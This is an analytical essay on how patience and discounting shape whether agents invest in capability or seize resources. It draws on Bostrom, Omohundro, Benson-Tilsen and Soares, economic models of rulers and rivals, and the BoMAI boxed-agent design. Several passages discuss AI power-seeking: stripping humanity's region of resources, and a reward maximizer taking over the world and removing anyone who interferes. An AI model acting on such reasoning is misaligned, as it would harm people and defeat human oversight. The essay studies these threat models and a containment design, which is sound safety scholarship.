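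He also lists reasons for a singleton not to develop a technology. The singleton might have no use for the technology, have values that forbid it, or have made a binding commitment against it. It might also worry about its own stability, as a world government would if a new weapon could help rebels. Because a singleton has no rivals, it would also lack some present-day motives for developing technology, such as arms races.

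Cost is another reason, and Bostrom mentions a singleton whose very high discount rate strongly discourages investment. He gives no figure, but we can calculate one for each project with the break-even rule from the drill example. An agent will refuse to build a drill that triples output after ten steps only if it discounts by more than 10% per step. If the project takes 1,000 steps to triple output, a discount of 0.11% per step is enough. A singleton planning over centuries could therefore reject major projects at a discount rate that most people would call low.

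### What a permanent improvement is worth

Bostrom builds on *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Omohundro (2008) argues that any system with goals will have drives to understand how it works and to improve itself. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of the accompanying talk, Omohundro (2009) bases the case for self-improvement on how long the benefit lasts, since a system that makes its algorithms more efficient or learns faster will perform better forever.

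He discusses costs only briefly. A change that subtly alters the system's goals would also last, so he expects systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves. He also expects a system to remove all its irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources. The talk contains no discount rate or rule for when a system should stop improving itself and start working.

Even a permanent benefit has limited value to an agent that discounts. Suppose an agent can raise its output by 1% forever if it stops work for one step. By the break-even rule, it should do so only if γ is above 0.990. If it has to stop for ten steps, γ must be above 0.999.

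Patience can also delay self-improvement. Suppose an upgrade would triple the agent's output immediately but has a one-in-ten chance of corrupting its goals, after which its work would be worthless by its present standards. Upgrading now is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times as much as never upgrading. Suppose also that ten steps of checking would remove the risk, and that the agent can keep working at its old rate meanwhile. Checking first is worth 1 + 2γ^10 times as much as never upgrading, where γ is the discount factor. This is more than 2.7 if γ is above about 0.984, so an agent at least that patient waits.

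Bostrom has a narrower view of which improvements are useful. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Inconsistent beliefs can make an agent accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but he points out that this matters little if the agent doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to offer them. A singleton has no such rivals. Omohundro would answer that a self-improving system considers every possible vulnerability, including those that nobody is exploiting yet. But repairing a vulnerability is only worthwhile if the repair takes few resources relative to the chance of ever needing it.

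### A model in which delay is free

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) try to express these arguments mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions can consume, preserve or produce resources.

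Technology counts as a resource in this model. For example, an agent might need a furnace among its resources to turn ore into steel. Similarly, it can't affect some regions until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to reach them by space travel.

The agent maximizes the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region. It chooses a finite sequence of actions that must end with a special action, HALT, in every region, so it also decides how long to continue. Because only the final states have value in themselves, ore dug at step 3 is worth no more than ore dug at step 3,000, and the agent loses no utility by building for a thousand steps first.

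A lone agent with no deadline doesn't have to choose between building and capturing. It can take some ore, build a drill, take the rest, and then turn everything into the final state it wants. The order matters only if a region changes by itself, which the model allows, because an opportunity might then disappear while the agent is busy elsewhere.

Some capability investments are also pointless for an agent that loses nothing by waiting. To represent computing power, Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a version of their model in which the agent can normally act only once every hundred steps, but can act more often if it acquires certain resources. If the regions don't change between its actions, the slow agent can reach the same final states as the fast one, so it has no reason to want the extra speed. The same applies to any technology that only saves time, though the agent still needs technology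 that makes new outcomes possible.

The theorems concern whether an agent will take resources even from regions it is indifferent to, meaning regions whose state does not affect its utility. A *cheap lunch* is a sequence of actions in one region that yields new resources without permanently using any up. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that can begin without borrowed resources.

By Theorem 1, if an optimal plan leaves enough resources unused for a cheap lunch in such a region, then at least one optimal plan takes resources there. The agent doesn't have to take them, since they might be useless to it.

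Every optimal plan takes resources from the region if those resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them (Theorem 2).

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Every optimal plan still takes resources from the region if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the agent could lose from any change in the region.

These results apply to building as well as to taking, because "resources" includes tools and techniques. But the formal definition of a cheap lunch is narrower than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to produce and generate it back later. The definition requires every action to preserve the resources it uses, and making a panel uses energy that is recovered only later. As written, the theorems cover borrowing a tool and returning it, but not an investment that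 leaves the agent with fewer resources for a while. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, the argument can easily be extended to such investments in most cases. As long as the other regions stay as they are, the agent can build the panels, wait until they have generated more energy than they took to make, and then carry out its original plan.

### The Bit Universe, with and without a deadline

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, permanently turning a 0 or 1 into an X and gaining one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip one bit per region between 0 and 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

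Suppose the agent starts without energy and cares about its home region, which contains four 0s, but not about an outlying region of four bits. If it uses only its home region, it has to burn two bits to flip the other two, so it ends with two 1s. It can flip all four if it burns the outlying bits instead. By Theorem 2, every optimal plan takes energy from the outlying region. By Theorem 3, the agent would still take energy there if it also valued that region's original state, as long as the value it stood to lose was less than the value of two 1s at home.

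In general, if there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all, or all but one, of the bits in a region the agent is indifferent to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent with no preferences about the region where humans live would strip it of resources whenever this yields a net gain. They think the gain is unlikely to be too small. By their figures, a square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other biomass on an average square meter hold roughly another 100 million joules.

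These figures also show how a deadline would change the agent's plans. The rest of this subsection is an illustration and not part of the paper's model. Burning the biomass counts as capture, and installing a solar panel counts as capability investment. If the panel converts a fifth of the sunlight into usable energy, it takes 50 days to supply as much energy as the biomass holds, even ignoring the energy needed to make the panel. An agent with a month left that can do only one gets more energy from burning the biomass. Bostrom's singleton can burn the biomass and then install the panel.

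In the simplest case, the agent can use five units of a resource to build equipment that returns one unit per step. Over H remaining steps it gains H − 5 units, so the equipment is worth building only if more than five steps remain. If the agent discounts at γ = 0.9, it needs at least eight steps. With no deadline, the returns are worth γ/(1−γ) in total, and the agent should build if that total exceeds 5, which requires γ above 0.833.

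A deadline can also remove the reason for capture. The agent in the Bit Universe needs five steps to get four 1s at home, because it must burn something before it can flip anything, and then it can flip only one bit per step. With three steps, it can flip at most two bits. Burning the other two bits at home could supply enough energy for that, so the agent gains nothing from the outlying region. With four steps, it could flip three bits, and the outlying region becomes useful again.

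With no limits at all, an agent may have no best time to stop accumulating. Suppose the equipment keeps returning a unit per step, the agent doesn't discount, and it can always use another unit. Stopping at any step is then worse than stopping one step later. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that all the sets in their model are finite. Without that assumption, an agent with unlimited patience might build and capture forever and never use what it has.

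### Discounting and a growing empire

In footnote 17, Bostrom raises a possible objection to endless expansion. Because nothing travels faster than light, an expanding agent's resources can grow only polynomially, for example as the cube of elapsed time. Exponential discounting eventually outweighs any polynomial growth, so it might seem that a discounting agent would at some point stop expanding.

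Bostrom answers that the agent discounts future costs as well as future gains. Suppose a probe costs c when the agent launches it and brings in resources worth V after a delay of d steps. Seen from today, a probe launched at time t is worth

γ^t · (γ^d·V − c).

The factor γ^t shrinks the total for later launches but never changes its sign. If the first probe is worth launching, so is one launched in a hundred million years. Discounting therefore doesn't make an expanding agent stop later.

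Discounting can, however, keep the agent from starting. The first probe is worth launching only if γ^d·V > c, where γ is the annual discount factor, d is the delay in years, V is the value of the resources and c is the cost of launching. If the resources are worth 100 times the cost but arrive after 1,000 years, γ must be above about 0.9954. An agent that discounts by 0.4% a year launches the probe. One that discounts by 0.5% a year doesn't, and it will make the same decision every year unless something changes.

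If one self-copying probe starts the whole expansion, the agent weighs the resources it spends on that probe against everything the expansion later brings in. Suppose the resources gained at step t grow as t². Bostrom says this is roughly how they would grow while colonization spreads outward through evenly distributed matter. With a discount factor of γ, their discounted total is proportional to γ(1+γ)/(1−γ)³. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this total by about 1,150, but makes a constant stream of income, like that from a drill, only 11 times as valuable. Patience therefore matters much more for starting an expansion than for building a drill.

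The argument in the footnote depends on V, c and d staying roughly the same. Bostrom imagines probes built near the frontier from recently captured material, so each new journey is about as long as the last. This works for an agent that can use resources wherever it finds them, such as one that wants paperclips anywhere in the universe. The argument fails for his agent that cares only about its home planet if the benefit has to travel back, because the delay d then grows with distance. With V = 100c and γ = 0.999 per year, expansion stops being worthwhile once the delay reaches about 4,600 years. A discounting agent that values only its home would eventually stop expanding, unless c fell almost to zero.

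### When to leave for another star

So far the agent has had to work for better technology. If technology improves without its effort, the agent only has to decide when to stop waiting and use what it has. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, studies this problem for voyages to other stars. He describes an incentive trap, in which a civilization may keep delaying its departure because it expects later, faster ships to overtake any it sends now. He finds, however, that for a given rate of growth, one departure date gives the earliest arrival.

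A simplified version shows why. Suppose today's ship needs 1,000 years for the journey, and the speed of new ships grows by 1% a year. A ship that leaves in year t arrives in year

t + 1000/1.01^t.

| Departure (year) | Travel time (years) | Arrival (year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 370 | 470 |
| 200 | 137 | 337 |
| 231 | 100 | 331 |
| 300 | 51 | 351 |
| 400 | 19 | 419 |

At first, a year of waiting shortens the journey by almost ten years. The saving shrinks as ships get faster. In about year 231, when the journey takes about 100 years (1 divided by the growth rate), another year of waiting shortens it by only one year. After that, waiting longer delays arrival. A civilization whose ships could already make the trip in less than 100 years should leave immediately.

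Kennedy's example is a journey of six light years to Barnard's Star. As quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), he estimates that with growth of about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, and the journey would then take 145 years. The simplified formula gives a journey of only 72 years if speed grows by 1.4% a year. If instead the energy available for the ship grows by 1.4% a year and speed grows as the square root of energy, speed grows half as fast and the formula gives about 144 years.

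Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, adds that a ship leaving at the best time arrives before any ship that leaves earlier or later. He advises against waiting beyond that date in the hope of a breakthrough. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, he explains that overall growth is the sum of many connected sectors, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change the general rate much.

Leaving now is like digging by hand, and waiting is like building the drill. With a single prize and no other cost, any discount factor between 0 and 1 leads to the same choice. A prize worth V that arrives in year A is worth γ^A·V today. This is largest when A is smallest, so every agent that discounts at all leaves in year 231, however patient it is. An agent with γ = 1 doesn't mind when it arrives. The discount factor affected the choice about the drill because digging by hand brought in ore during the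 ten steps it took to build the drill. Here the agent gets nothing until it arrives, whenever it leaves.

Patience matters again if launching uses resources or waiting is risky, and in both cases the more patient agent leaves earlier. The next table extends the simplified example. In the middle column, the agent spends resources at departure equal to a tenth of the prize's value on arrival. In the last column, launching uses none, but each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of a disaster that ends all chance of leaving, while a ship already on its way is safe.

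| γ per year | Best departure, no cost or risk | Best departure, with launch cost | Best departure, with risk while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 231 | 276 | 226 |
| 0.99 | 231 | 256 | 221 |
| 0.999 | 231 | 243 | 161 |
| 0.9999 | 231 | 242 | now |

An impatient agent that must spend resources on the launch waits for a faster ship, because it doesn't want to spend them long before it is rewarded. If waiting is risky, a very patient agent leaves at once on the slow ship available today, because it hardly minds a thousand-year journey and waiting raises the chance that it never leaves.

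Kennedy names economic collapse, disease and natural disasters as the main threats to continued growth, and he thinks all three have become less dangerous. Even an agent without rivals has to consider such risks.

### Would an agent with random desires bother?

Bostrom's argument assumes that technology and resources would help with almost any goal. Gallow replies in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad draws the same distinction and adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Theorem 3 doesn't apply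 to an agent like this in the regions model, because the agent would lose too much by stripping the region.

Gallow tests the argument with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. To represent this ignorance, Gallow assigns each possible world a random value. The values are independent of one another, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. If Sia then makes a single choice between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, she is no more likely to prefer building a new technology than not building it.

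With three or more acts to choose from, Sia is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many random values, which is rarely very high or very low, so an act with one certain outcome, whose value is a single random value, more often ranks highest. Gallow argues that the results of new technology and cognitive enhancement are hard to predict, so this bias may make Sia less likely to pursue them.

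The result depends on what a "possible world" includes. In Gallow's main cases, it includes both the outcome and what Sia does on the way to it. If she enjoys calculating digits of π, she may not want to stop to rearrange the atoms of humanity. Gallow criticizes earlier models, including the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for ruling out such preferences. The agent in their model cares only about the final state, so it doesn't mind delay. Gallow also doubts that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost, since a cost is whatever the agent doesn't want, and we don't know what Sia doesn't want. Even a probe that takes very little matter to build might require something she doesn't want.

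The best-known items on Bostrom's list seem least attractive in Gallow's milk example, where Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology would only make that person wait longer, but this depends on the distance as much as on the goal. If the store were as far away as the star in the simplified example, an agent with the same desire would wait 231 years for a faster ship. As with the drill and its deadline, the task is too short for investment to help, so the example gives little reason to doubt that agents with large and distant goals would invest.

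Gallow also finds a bias that partly supports Bostrom. When decisions come in sequence, Sia tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices later. In one example, she is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes with independent values and she doesn't discount, she takes the first only one time in ten. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1 and she discounts at γ = 0.5 per day, she takes the first about 73% of the time. An agent with random desires therefore tends to keep its options open only if it is reasonably patient.

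More choices don't always mean more safety or more resources. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she survives. Other things being equal, the bias toward having more choices later makes her more likely to play.

Tarsney replies to Gallow that if resources widen an agent's options in every direction, almost any agent will accept some risk to get them. Let B be the best expected utility it can get with the resources, S the best it can get without them, and L the utility of a bad outcome that follows if the attempt fails. The agent should try if the probability of failure is below

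(B − S)/(B − L).

Tarsney admits that treating resources as useful for every end is a considerable idealization. He also assumes that agents care only about final outcomes, so he and Gallow disagree partly about whether an agent's feelings about the process matter. Tarsney's assumption seems closer to the truth when the process is short and the outcome lasts for millions of years, at least for an agent that gives much weight to the distant future.

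The formula also shows that an agent's willingness to take risks depends on how much power it already has. Suppose outcomes have independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1, and failure is worth 0. An agent that would otherwise get a random outcome, with an average utility of 1/2, would on average accept up to a 49.5% risk of failure to be able to choose the best of 100 outcomes. An agent that can already choose the best of ten would accept only about 8% for the same ability. By this measure, an agent on its way to becoming a singleton has far more reason to take risks to gain resources than one that is already in control.

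## Rulers and rival groups who can produce or seize

Unlike a singleton, rulers and armed groups have rivals, and they usually seize what other people have produced. Ore stays in the ground while a robot builds its drill, but people who expect to be robbed produce less, and rivals who expect an attack buy weapons. Economists have studied these cases in two bodies of work that reach opposite conclusions about patience. In one, rulers with long planning horizons take less and build more. In the other, rival groups with long planning horizons spend more on arms and fight more often.

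### Bandits who leave and bandits who stay

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asks why most people in the territory of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated, even though Feng taxed them. He argues that a roving bandit, who relies on capture, takes what he finds and leaves, so his victims have little reason to produce anything he could take next time. A stationary bandit holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. He collects more if he takes only part of what people produce, because they then go on working and investing. He also makes capability investments by paying for order and other public goods that raise the income he can tax.

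The stationary bandit takes less than a plunderer, but Olson still expects him to choose the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. He also builds less than his subjects would want. If he collects a third of all income, he gets back only a third of whatever a project adds, so he pays for projects only while each extra dollar spent adds at least three dollars to national income. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call his share an "encompassing" stake and prove that a ruling majority whose members also earn income in the market takes less than an autocrat would. A ruler's restraint therefore depends on his share of future output as well as on his patience.

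Whether an autocrat seizes assets also depends on how long he expects to rule. If he only wants to get through the next year, he gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, defaulting on his debts, and printing money. In the extreme case, Olson writes, he becomes a roving bandit again.

Suppose the people of a territory earn 100 a year and hold 300 in wealth that the ruler could seize. He can take the 300 once, after which they produce nothing worth taking, or he can tax a third of their income every year. The taxes have a present value of 33.3/(1−γ), which is more than 300 if γ is above 0.889. The risk of losing power acts like extra discounting, as risk did for the robot, so a ruler with γ = 0.95 taxes if his yearly chance of losing power is below 6.4% and plunders if it is higher.

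Even a patient ruler, if he is certain to leave in twenty years, gains most by taxing for nineteen years and confiscating everything in the last, provided that his subjects don't expect it. If they do, they stop investing long before then. Olson argues that an autocrat's promise to respect property is never fully credible, because no judge can overrule him. He thinks this gave subjects a reason to favor dynasties, since a king who cares about his heirs plans beyond his own reign.

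The argument assumes that the ruler wants revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximizers. Olson himself thinks that the harm autocrats do to society comes mostly from their appetite for military power, prestige and more territory. Expecting a long reign can thus make a ruler more restrained at home while giving him more to spend on conquest abroad.

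### Evidence on tenure and property rights

Clague, Keefer and colleagues, including Olson, tested the theory across countries in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996). Nobody can observe how long an autocrat expects to rule, so they used the number of years he had already ruled instead. To justify this, they calculated how often autocrats faced coup attempts between 1948 and 1982. The rate was 32% in the first year of rule, 20% in the second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth. Because the risk falls fastest at the start, they used the logarithm of tenure, which gives the first three years much more weight than years ten to thirteen.

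They measured the security of property in six ways. One was the share of a country's money that people keep in banks rather than cash, since people who distrust banks and courts prefer cash. The others were currency depreciation, the gap between official and black-market exchange rates, a rating of default risk, and two commercial ratings of the risks to foreign investors.

Clague and colleagues report that property and contract rights are more secure under autocrats who have ruled longer. They describe the relationship as compelling and report that it holds when they check for reverse causation, sample selection and measurement error.

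Confiscation can lengthen a ruler's tenure, because an insecure autocrat can use what he seizes to pay his army and allies. He then has longer to build. Clague and colleagues point out that this would make the measured relationship weaker than the true one, since some long-serving rulers would owe their survival to confiscation. Good policies might also keep a ruler in power, which would make the relationship look stronger than it is. Clague and colleagues tested a correction for this second bias.

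Past tenure can also be a poor guide to a ruler's planning horizon. In Mexico, a president served a single six-year term, but the ruling party expected to govern for much longer. Clague and colleagues therefore used a second measure, the time since the ruling group took power. Their sample leaves out most communist countries, so it can't settle the objection about Stalin and Mao.

Other evidence is mixed. Polishchuk (2015), in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership*, cites one study in which countries with less government turnover tended to have less secure property rights, and another that linked an autocrat's longer tenure to better institutions. Democracies differ because their leaders often expect only a few years in office. Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1997), in *Democracy, Autocracy and the Institutions Supportive of Economic Growth*, argue that property rights in democracies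 probably depend on how long people expect democracy to last. Courts can protect investments from a leader who has no personal reason to care about them.

None of this evidence measures patience directly. A ruler who is certain to stay in power but hardly cares about next year would still plunder, and tenure data can't distinguish him from a patient one.

### How rivals turn growth into arms

A stationary bandit has a monopoly on theft in his territory, but when two groups can take from each other, both may do worse if they value the future more. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) show this with a two-period model in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, where the "shadow of the future" is the influence of later periods on present choices. In the model, waste increases with the weight the groups give to the future, their initial resources, the potential growth of resources and the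 effectiveness of conflict.

In the model in *Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future* (Hausken, 2008), each group divides its resources between joint production and arms, and the group with more arms gets a larger share of the output. Each group's resources in the second period are proportional to its payoff in the first, so a larger share in the first period gives a group more resources in the second.

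This example uses the same elements with simple numbers. Each group starts with ten workers. Output is the geometric mean of the two groups' numbers of productive workers, so it is ten if everyone produces. If the groups have equal numbers of soldiers, each gets half of the output. For each extra soldier a group has over its rival, the ratio of its share to its rival's rises by about 10%. In the second period, each group has six workers for every unit of output it received in the first.

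In the second period, two equal groups with more than ten workers each keep ten in production and make the rest soldiers. If both grow equally, the added workers all become soldiers, output stays at ten, and each group still gets five. A group can get more than five only by being larger than its rival. A group that cares about the second period therefore wants a larger share of first-period output, even if this reduces the total.

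If neither group can gain by changing its plan alone, the number of productive workers in each group in the first period is

10/(1 + γg/4),

where g is the growth factor, six in the example. The formula holds if growth is fast enough for the groups to arm in the second period as well.

| Discount factor | Growth factor | Productive workers per group, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.7 |
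| 0.5 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 4.3 |

The groups arm equally, so each still gets half of the output and neither gains a lead. At γ = 0.9, first-period output is 4.3 instead of 10, while second-period output is 10 in every row. Faster growth has the same effect as more patience because it turns a small lead in output into a larger lead in workers. More workers at the start would also go into arms rather than production.

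If the growth factor is below two, neither group ever has more than ten workers, and neither arms in either period, no matter how patient it is. Hausken reports this kind of threshold in the original model.

### Seizure as an investment

In that model the groups always divide the output. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014), two sides compete for a prize in every period and can either settle or fight. If they settle, they divide the prize, but both must keep paying for arms because neither can trust the other to disarm. If they fight, they destroy part of that period's prize. The loser drops out permanently, and the winner takes the whole prize in every later period without needing arms.

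Let D be the value that a fight destroys, and let E be what the two sides together spend on arms in each period of peace. A fight costs them D now and saves them E in every later period, which is worth γE/(1−γ) today. Taken together, the two sides therefore do better by fighting if

γ > D/(D + E).

Payments from one side to the other can't prevent the fight when γ is above this value. They change who gets the prize, but they don't remove the cost of staying armed.

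This is a break-even discount factor like the one for the drill. The attacker accepts destruction and risk now in return for a stronger position and lower costs later, so the seizure is itself an investment. A patient agent's willingness to invest can therefore lead it to seize, just as the far-sighted agent in the maze gained from trapping its rival.

The formula treats spending on arms as fixed. If the two sides choose how much to spend, they spend more when they are more patient, because each arms in proportion to the discounted value of winning. If a fight destroys half of one period's prize, winning is worth 9.5 times a period's prize at γ = 0.9 and 19.5 times at γ = 0.95. Spending on arms therefore more than doubles, which makes peace more expensive and fighting more likely.

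*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, applies the same reasoning to lawsuits. Someone who settles out of court may attract more claims, while winning in court can deter them. McBride and Skaperdas also note that civil wars since the Second World War have lasted more than seven years on average. The hope of lasting dominance could explain such long wars. Ignorance of the enemy's strength can't easily explain them, because by then each side should know how strong the other is. These cases are consistent with the model but don't test it, since nobody measured how much the parties valued the future.

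### The laboratory experiments

The 2014 paper includes a test with 72 subjects from a pool at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two anonymous subjects competed for 100 points per round. Each chose "split" or "flip", neutral words for settling and fighting. If both split, each received 50 points per round minus 30 for arms. If either flipped, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner received 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and received nothing after that.

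After each round, the match continued with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which served as the discount factor. Subjects knew the probability and chose only once per match. A fight destroyed 30 points and the two sides' arms cost 60 per round, so the break-even probability was 30/90, or one third.

| Continuation probability | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from a fight | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
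|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

McBride and Skaperdas compared the proportions with chi-square tests. The proportions differed significantly between 0 and 0.5 (χ² = 100.2) and between 0 and 0.75 (χ² = 119.3), both with p < 0.01. The difference between 0.5 and 0.75 was not significant (p = 0.33), which is unsurprising because both values are above the threshold.

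The tests count 384 choices at each probability, but only 72 people made them, and one person's choices are likely to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Still, the results for individuals showed the same pattern. Of the 72 people, 39 flipped more often at both higher probabilities than at zero, and only 4 flipped less often at both.

The experiment shows that many people respond to this incentive, but it doesn't show whether real conflicts have the same incentives. The subjects could not disarm, retaliate, talk or produce anything, and they knew that a single coin toss would settle the match for good.

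Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested a different reason for patient agents to fight, which is that a rival is about to become stronger. In the model, which comes from the political scientist James Fearon, side A offers side B part of a prize each period. B can accept or start a fight that gives the winner everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ now and a higher p₂ from the next period onward, and A can't bind itself not to exploit its later strength. B fights at once if

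γp₂ − p₁ > c(1−γ)²,

where c is B's cost of fighting. A's strength might grow because it is finishing a new weapon, in which case A's capability investment gives B a reason to attack first.

Tingley set p₁ at 0.3, p₂ at 0.7 and c at 0.2, which gives a threshold of γ = 0.5. The model predicts that B will always reject the first offer when the continuation probability is 0.7 and accept A's best offer when it is 0.3. In the second half of the experiment, with 36 subjects in each condition, subjects playing B rejected 63% of first offers at 0.7 and 51% at 0.3 (p = 0.08, one-tailed). When offers of less than half the prize are excluded, the rates are 61% and 45%, a significant difference. Subjects rejected more offers when the future mattered more, as predicted, but the effect was much smaller than the model implies, partly because they rejected so many offers even at 0.3.

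### Retaliation, trade and costlier wars

Game theorists usually expect the shadow of the future to help cooperation. The standard case is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose cheating brings a one-time gain of G, after which the other player retaliates and the cheater loses L in every later period. Cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above G/(G + L), so patient players can cooperate. In the laboratory experiments in Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, a greater chance of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behavior, as predicted.

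McBride and Skaperdas answer that a side that has eliminated its rival need not fear retaliation. They concede in the 2009 version that, for some discount factors, peaceful disarmament and war may both be possible. This fits the folk theorems, general results in which patience can make cooperation stable but does not guarantee it. Benoît and Krishna (1996) write in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that these theorems typically leave almost any outcome possible when the future matters a great deal.

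Trade gives each side another reason to spare the other. In Hausken's own model, each group makes one good, wants both, and can trade as well as raid and defend. Each group's second-period resources are proportional to its first-period production. A higher discount factor reduces raiding and defense in the first period, the opposite of the earlier result, but increases both in the second. It doesn't affect overall efficiency. Trade continues alongside raiding if attack takes enough resources relative to defense, or if raiders can use only part of what they take.

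Hausken attributes the reversal to exchange, but his model also makes the division of goods depend on the ratio of attacking to defending effort, whereas in the earlier model it depends on the difference in arms. A change of this kind can reverse the effect without any trade. Suppose that in the illustration with ten workers, each group's share of output equals its share of all soldiers, and everything else stays the same. Raising γ from 0 to 0.9 then increases each group's productive workers from 5.0 to 5.5. A lead in workers is worth less under this rule, and each group even benefits slightly when its rival grows, because the rival adds to their joint output.

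Greater patience can also make war more tempting when peace allows trade. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2022), in *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes*, model two countries that can trade only in peace. As in McBride and Skaperdas's model, peace is more stable when war is very destructive and the countries discount the future heavily. Large gains from trade can keep the peace even when war is only moderately destructive, but they don't reverse the effect of patience.

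Smith, Houser and colleagues, in *The Costs of Conflict*, object that earlier models make a fight with fists as destructive as one with missiles. In their model, destruction increases with the amount of arms and is permanent. Expecting more rounds still makes conflict more attractive, but only up to a limit, because the damage from fighting lasts as long as the savings on arms it brings. With the values in their main experiment, settling is better than fighting however many rounds the two sides expect.

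The experiment had 108 subjects at George Mason University and a continuation probability of 0.75. When each unit of arms destroyed a tenth of the prize in every round, subjects chose conflict 37.5% of the time. When a fight destroyed a tenth of the prize however many arms subjects had bought, they chose it 72.4% of the time. Subjects in the first condition bought about three units each, enough to destroy some 60% of the prize, so the greater destruction alone might explain why they fought less. Smith and colleagues didn't vary the continuation probability, so their experiment doesn't test the effect of patience.

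### What decides the direction

Patience makes an option more attractive if its costs come early and its benefits last. That option is seizure for a side that can win a decisive fight, but restraint for Olson's ruler. In the ruler example, plunder brings 266.7 more than taxation in the first year and 33.3 less in every later year, so he plunders if γ is below 266.7/(266.7 + 33.3), or 0.889. The same formula applies to cheating in the prisoner's dilemma, which also brings a gain now and a loss in every later period.

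Three conditions determine which case applies, and the numbers from McBride and Skaperdas's experiment show how much each matters. The table extends their model by changing one condition at a time.

| Situation | Discount factor above which fighting is better |
|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 0.33 |
| The loser has a 50% chance per period of recovering and rearming | 0.67 |
| Victory ends production or trade worth 20 points per period | 0.56 |
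| An enforceable treaty cuts joint arms spending from 60 to 10 points | 0.75 |
| Victory ends production or trade worth 60 points or more per period | None |
| An enforceable treaty removes all arms | None |

A fight is worthwhile only if the victory lasts long enough for the winner's savings to make up for the losses from fighting. The chance that the loser recovers acts as a hazard rate on those savings. In this example, if that chance is above two thirds per period, no amount of patience makes a fight worthwhile.

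The winner must also be able to keep most of the future output. Territory or ore may be worth as much after a war as before, but a workforce is worth less if it flees or stops investing. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to subjugate other tribes or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile.

Finally, fighting doesn't save on arms if both sides can safely disarm without it. This requires courts, inspectors or some other institution that can enforce the agreement against the stronger side. Such institutions are expensive and take time to build, so they are capability investments too. McBride and Skaperdas expect groups that value the future more to have a stronger incentive to build them. The patience that makes a decisive victory attractive can thus also lead rivals to build these institutions instead,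 if they can do so before one of them attacks.

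## An agent rewarded only within one closed episode

In McBride and Skaperdas's model, a fight can be worthwhile because the winner goes on saving for many periods afterwards. An agent that gets no reward after a fixed time can't gain this way. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses this fact to design an AI system that would eventually have no reason to seek power in the outside world, however intelligent it became.

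Cohen and colleagues start from a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that maximizes reward over its whole life may at first do the tasks people set. But if it becomes able to take over the world, it can set its own reward to the maximum and remove anyone who might interfere. They regard this as correct behavior for a reward maximizer.

### The sealed room

Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator starts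 it.

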